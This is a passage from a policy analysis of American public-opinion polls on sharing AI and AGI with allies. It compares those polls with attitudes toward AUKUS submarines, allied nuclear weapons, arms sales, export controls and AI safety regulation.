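Kwong also tested whether arguments about AUKUS would change people's minds. YouGov gave 1,000 Americans a short description of the submarine plan and asked for their opinion. It then split them into four groups, had each group read one argument for the plan and one against it, and asked for their opinion again. The arguments were about the merits of the agreement in one group, and about its effects on alliances, American security or trust in the other three.

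Only the arguments about alliances produced a statistically significant change. Respondents who saw them read that Taiwan welcomed the partners' efforts, and that France and many other European allies opposed the plan because Australia had cancelled an order for French submarines. Support fell by four points, "don't know" answers rose by four, and opposition did not change. Of those who had supported the plan at first, 23 percent switched to "don't know". Kwong concludes that the messages confused people more than they persuaded them.

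Americans might react similarly if an administration offered allies a part in developing AGI. Few might oppose the offer at first, but supporters might become unsure once they heard that some allies object. Forethought's plan would leave France and most other NATO countries out of the founding group, so critics could make much the same argument against it. But Kwong did not attribute the arguments to any politician, and voters who heard them from their own party's leaders might take a firmer position.

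In the published figures, South Korea's submarine plans are more popular with Americans than Australia's. The Korea Economic Institute of America (KEI), which also published Kim's report, found in its 2026 survey that 58 percent of Americans support South Korea's development of nuclear-powered submarines, including 64 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats. KEI is registered in the United States as an agent of a South Korean public corporation, so it has an interest in favorable findings about the alliance, although YouGov conducts its surveys.

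The two polls asked different questions, so the 24-point difference from the Australian figure doesn't show that Americans trust South Korea more. The United States Studies Centre asked people how far they agreed with a statement and let them answer "neither agree nor disagree", which attracts people without a firm view. The wording also differed, since "development" suggests that South Korea would build its own submarines, whereas "have" could mean that the United States supplies them.

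### Nuclear weapons in allied hands

An ally would control any nuclear weapons it built, and the United States could not prevent their use. In 2024 KEI asked Americans whether they would support or oppose various countries developing an independent nuclear capability. The table combines results from two KEI reports, *American Public Opinion on US Foreign Policy in East Asia* (2024) and *America's Nuclear Red Line* (2025).

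| Country | Support, 2024 (%) | Oppose, 2024 (%) | Support, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 29 | 39 | 24 |
| Japan | 27 | 44 | 24 |
| South Korea | 24 | 48 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 8 | 65 | not reported |
| Qatar | 7 | 65 | not reported |
| Saudi Arabia | 7 | 69 | not reported |

More Americans opposed than supported nuclear weapons for every country on the list, though support was about three to four times as high for the three treaty allies as for the three Gulf states. Majorities of both parties opposed South Korea having nuclear weapons in 2025, and the Korea Economic Institute of America reported total opposition of 71 percent in 2026.

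Americans' opposition to a Japanese or South Korean bomb is partly opposition to nuclear weapons in general. When KEI asked in 2024 which nuclear powers should be able to keep their weapons, 49 percent chose the United States, 38 percent Britain, and 30 percent France, while 39 percent said no country should have them. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Want a Nuclear-Free World* reports that in 2020, 66 percent thought no country should be allowed nuclear weapons, including 78 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Another 11 percent would allow them only to the United States and its allies. Opposition to a Japanese or South Korean bomb is therefore weak evidence that Americans want to keep powerful technology for themselves.

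Americans are more concerned about some countries having nuclear weapons than others. In late July 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,559 adult citizens how concerned they were about various countries having them. Eighty-five percent were very or somewhat concerned about North Korea, 82 percent about Iran, 72 percent about Pakistan, 69 percent about Saudi Arabia, 64 percent about Israel and 51 percent about Ukraine. Ukraine and Saudi Arabia have no nuclear weapons, so the answers about them were hypothetical. Only 45 percent identified Israel as a nuclear power, so some respondents may not have known that it has nuclear weapons.

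Americans are also less worried about the spread of nuclear weapons in general than about particular adversaries. When Kwong asked people to rank five nuclear threats, 48 percent put the spread of weapons and weapons technology to other states last, behind the nuclear capabilities of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. People can apparently oppose an ally getting nuclear weapons without seeing it as a pressing danger.

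Americans are more willing to protect allies with American nuclear weapons. Most people in AP-NORC's February poll considered this at least a moderate priority. KEI interprets Americans' opposition to allies having their own nuclear weapons as confidence in this arrangement. It also notes that in several polls, more than 70 percent of South Koreans favoured having their own bomb, partly because they doubt that the American guarantee is reliable. Allies might similarly doubt an American promise to share the benefits of AGI if Washington kept the system to itself.

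### Which forms of stake these cases resemble

Selling an ally access to AGI would resemble an arms sale, because the ally would be paying for an American product. It would also resemble the nuclear guarantee if the model ran in American data centres, because the United States would still operate it and could cut off the service. The United States would therefore keep more control than it does over a missile it has sold. Americans support both arms sales to well-liked countries and nuclear protection for allies, which suggests that most would accept selling access to AGI. Support would probably vary with the buyer, as it does for weapons.

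Joint development of AGI most resembles AUKUS, particularly the new class of submarine that Australia and Britain plan to develop together. The 56 percent support for closer defence supply chains is further evidence that people accept this kind of cooperation. But an AGI project could affect Americans' jobs within a few years, so they would be less likely to ignore it than a submarine programme, which takes decades and attracts little public attention.

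None of these cases closely resembles giving allies a share of the gains from AGI. In an arms sale, the ally pays the United States, whereas a share of AGI's profits would go to the ally. A Reagan Institute question from November 2025 is closer to the idea of public ownership. Fifty-six percent of respondents supported the US government taking an ownership stake in companies whose products, such as semiconductors, matter to national security. These supporters might object to giving foreigners part of the equity.

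These polls are also weak evidence of whether Americans would give allies a say in the rules for AGI or a veto over it. American law generally requires a country that has bought American weapons to get Washington's permission before passing them on, so in arms sales the United States holds a veto over its allies. An allied veto over AGI would reverse this. Even the opponents of a South Korean bomb were rejecting a weapon that South Korea would control, not South Korean control over an American weapon.

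The nuclear case is more relevant to a decision to give allies a model's weights, because an ally with the weights and enough computing power could run the system without American permission and possibly remove its safeguards. Americans who regard AGI as a comparably powerful weapon might oppose sharing the weights as strongly as they oppose allies having nuclear weapons, even if they accepted selling access to the same model.

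The partisan divide over weapons also differs from the one over shared decisions. Democrats are much more willing than Republicans to compromise with allies. On South Korean submarines, however, Republicans were eight percentage points more supportive than Democrats, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. In 2019, Republicans were also less likely to think that arms sales make the country less safe. A Republican administration might therefore find it easier to persuade its voters to support giving allies advanced technology than to support giving them votes in shared decisions.

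### Copying and civilian use

Unlike most weapons, an AI model can be shared without giving up the original. If Australia receives a submarine, the United States has one fewer, and Smeltz suggests that reports of shrinking American stockpiles may have reduced support for aid to Ukraine. This concern about depletion would mostly not apply to AI, although allies would still compete with Americans for computing power. But anyone who stole a model's weights from an ally could make unlimited copies, and the United States could not recover them.

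Fear of China could make this risk politically important. In its 2025 survey, the Reagan Institute asked what American trade policy on semiconductors should prioritize. Fifty-five percent chose preventing China's military from developing advanced AI, while 36 percent chose making sure that American companies can sell their technology abroad. The question did not mention allies, but the result suggests that many voters would give up some sales to keep the technology from China. Opponents of an AGI partnership could argue that every additional country makes a leak more likely.

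Intelligence is similar to AI in that the United States can choose what to share but can't stop the recipient from copying it. In 2002, most Americans favoured sharing intelligence to combat terrorism. But that was a year after the September 11 attacks and concerned a common enemy, so it is weak evidence of how people would feel about sharing a technology that also gives American companies a commercial advantage.

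Unlike a missile, AI also has civilian uses, which could make sharing it more acceptable. In Kim's survey, 50 percent of respondents said the United States and South Korea should cooperate on technology, the most popular answer, while only 20 percent supported a South Korean nuclear weapon. An AGI agreement would probably meet less resistance if an administration described it as cooperation on medicine and industry rather than as a transfer of military power.

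A civilian purpose may not be enough to win public support for sharing technology when people distrust the recipient. In YouGov's July poll, 31 percent approved of helping Saudi Arabia develop civilian nuclear energy and 44 percent disapproved. Some of those who disapproved may dislike nuclear energy or subsidies for a rich country. Others presumably suspected that Saudi Arabia would also use the technology for military purposes, and they could have the same suspicion about a recipient of an AI system that can both design drugs and plan cyberattacks.

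## What Americans say about developing AI with allies

Far more Americans want the United States to develop AI with other countries than alone, but the pollster who found this did not mention anything the United States would have to give up. When a pollster mentions foreign influence over American companies, about half of Republicans still support common safety standards, but Republicans are much more supportive of making allies follow American rules.

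### Gallup's question about partners

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition, asked a nationally representative sample of adults how the United States should advance its AI technology. Vigers and Lall report that 42 percent chose working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent chose working with a smaller group of the closest allies, and 14 percent chose working independently. The remaining quarter chose none of the three. A majority of all respondents, 61 percent, therefore chose to work with allies.

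Two of the three options involved allies, which may have inflated the result. Someone picking at random would choose one of those two options two-thirds of the time. Among people who picked an option, 81 percent chose one involving allies, so the preference is probably real but weaker than it first appears.

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose the broad coalition, by 58 percent to 30, but only 19 percent of Republicans wanted the United States to work alone. If a quarter of Republicans also chose none of the options, about 26 percent would have chosen the smaller group, and about 56 percent would have favoured working with allies of some kind. Part of the 28-point gap between the parties may therefore reflect disagreement about how many allies to work with.

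Forethought's plan has nine founding members, which makes it closer to Gallup's smaller group than to its broad coalition, the more popular of the two allied options. The broad coalition also included "friendly countries", so some respondents may have been thinking of countries with no defence treaty with the United States.

In the same survey, 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 40 percent must have wanted both American superiority and allied partners. Many of them probably pictured a project led by the United States with help from allies, rather than an equal partnership.

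Gallup's options left out most of what makes such a project controversial. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists shared costs and access to allies' resources among the advantages for the US government. The disadvantages it lists include having to share decisions, access and benefits, and the security risks of involving more people. Gallup did not ask respondents to weigh any of these.

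The Gallup result is good evidence that Americans support developing AI with allies in principle. It is weaker evidence that they support selling allies access to finished AI, because Gallup did not ask about that, although someone who is happy to build AI with Japan would presumably let Japan use it. It provides almost no evidence about whether Americans would give allies a share of the gains, a say in the rules or a veto, because a respondent could have imagined allies sending researchers and chips to a project that the United States owns and directs.

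In June 2025, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked Americans about compromising with allies. Its question did mention a drawback, though it was not about AI. Sixty percent of Americans accepted compromise, almost the same as the 61 percent who chose one of Gallup's options for developing AI with allies. Among Republicans, 38 percent accepted compromise, while an estimated 56 percent would develop AI with allies. The surveys had different subjects, but the gap suggests that many Republicans want allies' help without giving them power over American decisions.

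Gallup's figures may also be out of date, because they predate the war with Iran and the fall in allies' ratings in 2026. Gallup surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026 and found less optimism than a year earlier about what AI will do for the economy and jobs, but its summary of the results doesn't mention partners.

### Who should run the most capable systems

RAND's 2025 survey about whom people would trust to run advanced AI was more directly about control. The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how the odds of choosing a given arrangement over that answer varied with each attitude, holding respondents' other attitudes, age, sex and income constant.

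In the model, people who thought American leadership in AI more important were more likely to choose each of the answers other than "none of the above", including "no oversight necessary". Many of those who chose "none of the above" may therefore have had no opinion, since people who care about a subject tend to pick something. But distrust could also explain the choice, because a person who dislikes AI altogether might care little about who leads and trust nobody to run it.

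Respondents who rated monitoring advanced AI as more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. Each extra point on the ten-point importance scale was associated with about 23 percent higher odds of choosing one. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI was associated with 14 percent higher odds of choosing the US government and 11 percent higher odds of choosing private firms, but had no significant association with the odds of choosing a multinational partnership.

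Sargent and colleagues suggest that the public may not accept non-American institutions until tensions with rivals ease. If so, an administration that presented AGI mainly as a race with China could undermine its own case for sharing control. A simpler explanation is that people worried about China may have avoided the partnership because they thought China might be a member. They might have had no objection to a partnership with Britain and Japan.

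Few Americans think international organisations should be most responsible for regulating advanced technologies such as AI and quantum computing. *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation* (Smeltz and El Baz, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 1,022 adults in which 5 percent chose international organisations, 21 percent chose the federal government and 26 percent chose a consortium of specialist researchers and academics.

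International bodies had far more support in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The survey asked who should make decisions about developing expert-level AI (close to AGI) and superhuman AI. The top three choices for both were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. The companies developing AI came fourth.

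The word "scientific" may explain the difference. People in both surveys favoured experts and seem not to mind foreign ones. That would help a joint project modelled on CERN more than one run by a council of allied governments. An administration could perhaps use this preference when describing its offer, but opponents would quickly point out who appoints the scientists and who can outvote whom.

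### Common safety standards

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, is the best recent test of support for giving allies a say in AI rules. It asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI. Voters first read that supporters think coordination with allies would make standards more effective and stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. They also read that opponents think international agreements could "give foreign governments influence over U.S. companies" and slow American progress while China continues without restrictions.

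Fifty-five percent of respondents favoured developing AI with allies, 26 percent were opposed and 19 percent were not sure. Republicans were in favour by 49 percent to 33, a lead just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Democrats were in favour by 55 percent to 28, and independents by 60 percent to 16. The six-point gap in support between Republicans and Democrats is within the margin of error and far smaller than the 28-point gap in Gallup's survey.

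Although the gap between the parties was small, the rest of the poll suggests that Republicans like AI rules a good deal less when other countries help to write them. The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters about seven other AI policies, such as safety tests before release and protection for whistleblowers, again giving arguments on both sides. Republican support for those seven ranged from 65 to 72 percent, at least 16 points higher than for shared standards. Democrats supported the seven policies about as much, at 56 to 72 percent, but their 55 percent support for shared standards was only just below that range.

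The preceding questions probably raised support for the proposal, much as earlier questions seem to have affected YouGov's results on alliances. Voters had been asked about AI's dangers, and 84 percent had just agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful systems. Support might have been lower if the poll had opened with questions about jobs or competition with China.

Shared standards also give allies much less than a stake in an AGI project would. The U.S. government can agree on a safety test with Germany and still let American companies keep their models and profits. A later administration could also leave the agreement.

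Americans showed no clear preference between national and international AI regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, but they could still be divided. Respondents had first said how strongly they agreed that their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces [its] national sovereignty". People at opposite ends of that scale might prefer opposite kinds of AI regulation, leaving no clear preference overall.

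### Exports and data centres

Recent polls on AI exports have mostly asked about keeping technology from adversaries, especially China. Their questions mention allies as places through which technology might leak, or as governments that should help stop it. The table shows results from the June poll and from the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), which is based on a survey of 1,023 likely voters on 18 June.

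| Policy | All (%) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Independents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work with other countries on shared AI safety standards | 55 | 55 | 49 | 60 |
| Make AI companies protect their systems from foreign governments | 70 | 65 | 71 | 74 |
| Limit sharing of AI with China, Russia and other adversaries | 64 | 61 | 72 | 59 |
| Strengthen congressional oversight of chip exports to countries of concern | 66 | 63 | 72 | 61 |
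| Require security checks on exported AI chips | 60 | 57 | 68 | 54 |
| Require allies to match US controls on chipmaking exports to China | 63 | 59 | 77 | 50 |

Republicans were 28 points more likely to support making allies match American export controls than to support writing safety standards with other countries. For Democrats the difference was four points. The questions differ in other ways, and mentioning China probably made export controls more attractive. Still, the larger difference among Republicans is what one would expect from Trubowitz and Burgoon's account of nationalism, because matching controls would extend American authority while shared standards would limit it.

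An administration might be able to use this preference. The Netherlands and Japan produce much of the world's chipmaking equipment, and both are founding members in Forethought's plan. If they agreed to American export controls in return for a place in the project, Republicans could see the agreement as a gain for the United States. But the voters in this poll were thinking of a requirement, and some would object to trading a place in the project for something they believe Washington can demand.

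Selling AI to allies appears compatible with these attitudes. In the AI Policy Institute's later poll, 64 percent wanted to restrict sales of advanced chips when national security requires it, while 25 percent wanted to maximise exports. Most voters probably see Canada as less of a security risk than China. They would also expect conditions, since 60 percent supported security checks on exported chips and 15 percent opposed them.

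The 70 percent support for protecting AI systems from foreign governments is harder to reconcile with joint development, because "foreign governments" literally includes allies. Respondents were probably thinking of Chinese hackers, since the question was about cybersecurity. But opponents of a joint project could still cite the result and ask why Washington would share technology that it makes companies protect.

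Joint development could also mean building data centres in allied countries. The June poll is only indirectly relevant, because it asked voters whether to ban new data centres in their own community or allow them with safeguards such as safety rules and help for displaced workers. Forty-seven percent would allow them and 38 percent would ban them, with Democrats evenly split. Some people who don't want a data centre nearby might welcome one in Norway or Canada. Others might object that the jobs were going abroad or that a foreign government could seize the equipment.

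American attitudes to South Korea are slightly more encouraging. In Kim's 2025 report, technology was the most popular area for cooperation with the country. The Korea Economic Institute of America found in 2026 that Americans had become less favourable to foreign investment in general but still viewed South Korean investment positively. Neither result concerns AI specifically, but both suggest that Americans would be more receptive to a project with a named, well-liked partner than to one with "foreign investors".

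### Treaties that include rivals

Support for international AI rules was highest in a February 2024 consultation by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which briefs people on a proposal and shows them arguments for and against it before asking for a decision. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 77 percent of respondents, including 71 percent of Republicans and 84 percent of Democrats, wanted the United States to work towards a treaty regulating large-scale AI. The treaty would require members to disclose information about their AI programmes and accept inspections, and an international agency would monitor compliance.

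Republican support for foreign inspection of American AI projects is surprising if Republicans object to all outside authority, because inspection sacrifices sovereignty. One explanation is that the treaty would impose the same limits on rivals that joined and provide for pressure on countries that stayed out. A veto for allies would constrain the United States but not China, so people could consistently support the treaty and oppose the veto.

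The consultation's format also raised the figure, because participants had to choose between favouring and opposing the treaty, whereas the AI Policy Institute let voters say they were not sure about shared standards. Among voters who gave an opinion, 68 percent supported shared standards, including 60 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats. Republican support was 11 points lower than in the Maryland consultation, and Democratic support was 18 points lower. The proposals differ, but the larger gap among Democrats might reflect distrust of the Trump administration as a negotiator.

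The Maryland researchers held another consultation in the summer of 2025. The only treaty it covered was a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and fire on targets without a human decision. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 74 percent of the 1,202 adults favoured the ban, compared with 81 percent in 2024. The 2024 study, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed registered voters, so the fall may be partly due to including people who are less involved in politics.

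Some participants in the 2025 consultation also found an objection to the treaty convincing but supported the treaty anyway. They read an argument that autonomous weapons are accurate, that countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage, and that the United States should not restrict itself. Sixty-five percent of Republicans found this argument convincing, but 75 percent still supported the treaty. Support was not always enthusiastic. On a scale from 0 to 10, 66 percent of all participants rated the proposal above 5, which the Program for Public Consultation had labelled "just tolerable".

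Negotiating with a rival can appeal even to people who want no outside authority over American AI. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, surveyed 750 Republican voters in May 2026. Of these, 77 percent supported Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China and 9 percent opposed it. But the question included the claims that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules" and that America would set the global standard. Respondents were endorsing an American victory and a president most of them like, so the result doesn't show that they would accept rules written jointly with anyone.

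Americans can also support a deal with China without wanting to share technology with it. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to ban advanced chip sales to China, surveyed 1,000 registered voters through YouGov that same month. Sixty-six percent wanted Trump to seek a deal for closer economic cooperation with Beijing, and 58 percent would ban all sales of AI chips to China, so at least 24 percent held both views.

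## Wanting to lead in AI and wanting to slow it down

Most American voters want the United States to stay ahead in AI, and most also want companies to hold back until they can show that their systems are safe. In the June 2026 poll behind the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), 71 percent cared more about keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage than about giving developers freedom to innovate, and 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Together, these results mean that at least 53 percent held both views. Either view could lead someone to support or oppose sharing AGI with allies.

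### How much Americans want to lead

Most Americans think it is important for the United States to lead in AI. Gallup put the share at 79 percent in 2025. The main figure in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) is lower, at 43 percent, because it includes only people who called American leadership "extremely" or "very" important. Another 34 percent chose "somewhat", which brings the total to 77 percent.

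Two other pollsters asked related questions. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) used a scale from 0 to 10. AP-NORC asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The table separates strong support from support of any strength.

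| Survey | What people rated | Strong support (%) | Any support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | The US having more advanced AI than other countries | not reported | 79 |
| RAND, spring 2025 | The US being the world leader in developing and using AI | 37 (10 out of 10) | 72 (6 or higher) |
| Pew, June 2026 | The US being the world's leader in developing AI | 43 (extremely or very important) | 77 (at least somewhat important) |
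| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Competing with other countries like China | slightly under half (extremely or very important) | not reported |

The surveys roughly agree that about three-quarters of Americans want the country to lead in AI, and that about two in five feel strongly about it. Support doesn't seem to have weakened between 2025 and 2026, but none of these pollsters has published a repeat of its own question, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

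Gallup compared the United States with "other countries", which include allies such as Britain and Japan, so a person who agreed might object to any project that brought those allies up to the American level. A person who wants the United States to be a "world leader" might not object, because a leader can have partners.

Republicans care more than Democrats about the United States leading in AI. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats called leadership extremely or very important. Including those who called it somewhat important, the figures were 86 and 69 percent. The gap disappeared when the AI Policy Institute mentioned America's enemies in its question, and 77 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans chose strategic advantage over more freedom for AI companies. Democrats may care more about keeping AI from adversaries than about coming first,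 or they may have disliked the idea of giving AI companies more freedom.

Leading in AI is also a lower priority than several other goals. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Competing with China ranked below both, and slightly below promoting innovation.

### What the wish to lead implies for allies

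Someone who wants America to lead could oppose sharing AGI because it would help other countries catch up, or favour it because allies could help the United States stay ahead of China. But the second reason appeals only to people who worry about China, and fewer Americans do than before.

Kafura (2026) reports in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* that Americans rated their feelings towards China at 39 out of 100 in July 2026, up from 26 in August 2024. Ratings rose among Republicans, Democrats and independents. The Reagan Institute found that 46 percent wanted countering Chinese military power to be a major focus of foreign policy in June 2026, down from 54 percent in 2023. The wish to lead in AI apparently hasn't weakened along with these concerns, which suggests that it doesn't come mainly from fear of China.

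RAND reached a similar conclusion in a different way. People who said they were more familiar with AI considered American leadership more important, after RAND controlled for sex, education and age. They were not noticeably more concerned about China taking the lead. RAND infers that many Americans want to lead because they see the technology as an opportunity. People who follow AI could also want to lead because they hear more talk of a race, but that should have made them more worried about China as well. If RAND is right, telling these people that allies would help beat China would not address their main reason for wanting to lead.

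The argument might still persuade the voters who are hardest for an administration to win over. Kafura found that 63 percent of MAGA Republicans wanted to limit the growth of China's power, while 57 percent of other Republicans, 64 percent of moderate and conservative Democrats, and 72 percent of liberal Democrats preferred cooperation and engagement. Democrats are already much more willing than Republicans to share decisions with allies, so they have less need for a reason based on China.

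An administration could instead argue that the United States has fallen behind and needs help. Pew found that 36 percent of Americans think China is more advanced in developing AI, while 12 percent think the United States is. But Republicans, who care more about leading, are less likely than Democrats to think China is ahead (30 percent versus 43 percent).

The belief may also be shallow. *People around the world see a winner on AI* reports a survey by the British firm Public First in which just over half of Americans still saw their country as the dominant AI power. Half of Pew's respondents said that the two countries were about equal or that they weren't sure, but three-quarters of those who named a country named China, so those extra options can't easily explain why the surveys differ. Perhaps "dominant" makes people think of large American companies, while "more advanced" makes them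 think of technical progress.

Evidence conflicts on whether wanting to lead in AI makes voters less willing to cooperate with other countries. Republicans are keener than Democrats to lead and less keen to coordinate AI rules with other countries. Older voters, however, are keener than younger ones on both leading and cooperating. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 87 percent of voters aged 65 and over chose strategic advantage, compared with 54 percent of those under 35, and 61 percent of the older group supported shared safety standards, compared with 44 percent of the younger group. The difference between the parties therefore probably has more to do with their views of international agreements in general than with the wish to lead.

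### How much Americans would give up for safety

Americans usually favor caution when pollsters ask them to choose between caution and speed in AI, but the size of the majority depends on which drawbacks of caution the question mentions. Vigers and Lall report that 80 percent of Americans would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) and a questionnaire published by Fox News (2026) report similar majorities in two Fox News polls. A survey of 1,000 registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2026) found a much narrower lead for caution.

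| Poll | Cautious answer | Competing answer | Cautious (%) | Competing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80 | 9 |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80 | about 20 |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict regulation that might let countries like China lead is the bigger risk | 43 | 33 |
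| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect the public, even if it slows innovation | Promote innovation, even if it increases risks to the public | 80 | 19 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Focus more on reviewing advanced models for safety | Focus more on helping American companies develop AI quickly | 69 | 19 |

Mentioning China can't be the whole reason for Napolitan's lower figure, because Fox News also mentioned China in December. Fox News asked people to choose between care and speed, and few would argue against being careful, while Napolitan described strict government regulation that might make the United States lose its lead. Napolitan also let people say they weren't sure, and 23 percent did. Among those who took a side, 57 percent chose the cautious answer.

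Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might cede its lead to China. More Republicans favoured regulation on those terms than opposed it. A year earlier, the same polling firm, Change Research, had found that a majority supported keeping America's lead. People who want both safety and the lead seem to put safety first when they have to choose.

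Weapons may be an exception. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 39 percent of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 48 percent opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent. An administration could probably use news of a Chinese breakthrough to build support for an AGI project, though not necessarily for including allies in it.

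### Growing caution and a possible party split

Americans have become more negative about AI since 2025. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) reports that 39 percent told the Chicago Council in July 2026 that the benefits of AI are not worth its social and political risks, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Twenty-one percent said the benefits are worth the risks, and 40 percent said they didn't know enough to judge.

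The 12-point rise may be partly due to wording, because the 2025 question also covered quantum computing. But other pollsters have found the same trend in questions about AI alone. Gallup (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent in a year, almost back to its 2023 level. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent.

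In the Chicago Council's surveys, the share of people who think there is too little regulation of advanced technologies rose from 44 to 52 percent between 2025 and 2026, but it fell from 71 to 63 percent among those with an opinion. Over the same period, the share who didn't know enough to answer fell from 37 to 16 percent, and the share who think there is too much regulation doubled to 15 percent. This comparison is also affected by the change in wording, but it suggests that opposition to regulation is growing as people learn about AI.

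Opinion also varies within the parties. El Baz and Bach report that 70 percent of liberal Democrats but only 43 percent of moderate and conservative Democrats think there is too little regulation. Among Republicans, 40 percent of MAGA supporters and 54 percent of the rest agree. An administration that presented allied oversight as a form of regulation might therefore find more sympathy among non-MAGA Republicans than among moderate and conservative Democrats.

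The parties may be moving apart on the pace of AI. In a YouGov (2026) survey completed on 1 June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in AP-NORC's late September poll, the figures were 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Between the two polls, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, and Trump opposed one because of competition with China.

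Republicans may have been following Trump, as the theory of elite cues would predict, but the comparison can't establish that because the two pollsters use different panels and define the parties differently. The national figure has barely changed. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, compared with 63 percent in a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

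### Whether caution favours shared oversight

Caution about AI can lead people to favour shared oversight of an AGI project only if they would accept such a project at all. The AI Policy Institute's poll offers some evidence on how many would reject any project. In the poll, 63 percent chose a temporary ban on building more powerful systems over no regulation, but only 21 percent chose the ban over a set of mandatory safety measures. Most cautious voters therefore seem willing to accept more powerful AI if they trust the safeguards. The institute campaigns for such safeguards and described them in appealing terms, so the 21 percent may be too low.

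Forethought's proposal to give allied leaders kill switches might appeal to some American voters. The AI Policy Institute found that 86 percent of voters, including 83 percent of Republicans, want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. But the institute didn't tell respondents who would control the switch, and many of them might object to giving one to an allied leader such as the German chancellor.

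Distrust of institutions could hurt or help a joint project. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 67 percent of Americans didn't trust the government to regulate AI and 59 percent didn't trust companies to manage it responsibly. Some of these people might welcome allied governments as a check on Washington, while others would see no reason to trust eight more governments.

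Fox News asked about caution and cooperation in the same May survey. Fifty-one percent wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of innovation. But about six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, while about six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. More than a third of Republicans must therefore have put protecting the public first and also wanted the United States to regulate AI independently.

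The two parties were similarly cautious but gave different answers about coordination, which is fairly good evidence that caution alone doesn't make people favour cooperation. However, the question forced a choice, and Republicans were more favourable to shared standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll, which didn't force one.

In the 2025 consultation on autonomous weapons, majorities of both parties supported both caution and international oversight. The Program for Public Consultation gave participants the argument that a country should err on the side of caution and ban weapons that might malfunction in war. Seventy-eight percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats found it convincing, and about as many supported the treaty, which included UN inspections. But unlike allied oversight of an American project, the treaty would also bind rivals.

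No published survey appears to break down support for sharing AI with allies by how cautious people are about AI or how much they want the United States to lead in it. The nearest evidence is a statistical analysis of RAND's 2025 survey, which linked support for monitoring AI with a preference for a multinational partnership to do the monitoring. Fox News and the AI Policy Institute could each publish a closer test without another poll, because each has already asked its respondents about both caution and cooperation.

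### AI and the gap between rich and poor countries

In June 2026, Pew asked how AI would affect inequality between countries, which was the closest it came to asking about a share of the gains from AI. Fifty-one percent expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, 7 percent expected it to narrow the gap, 16 percent expected little difference and 25 percent weren't sure. Sixty percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans expected a wider gap.

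These answers are predictions, so they don't show whether people want the United States to do anything about the gap. Someone could expect AI to make rich countries richer and welcome that because they live in one. The partisan difference may also reflect general pessimism about AI, which is more common among Democrats.

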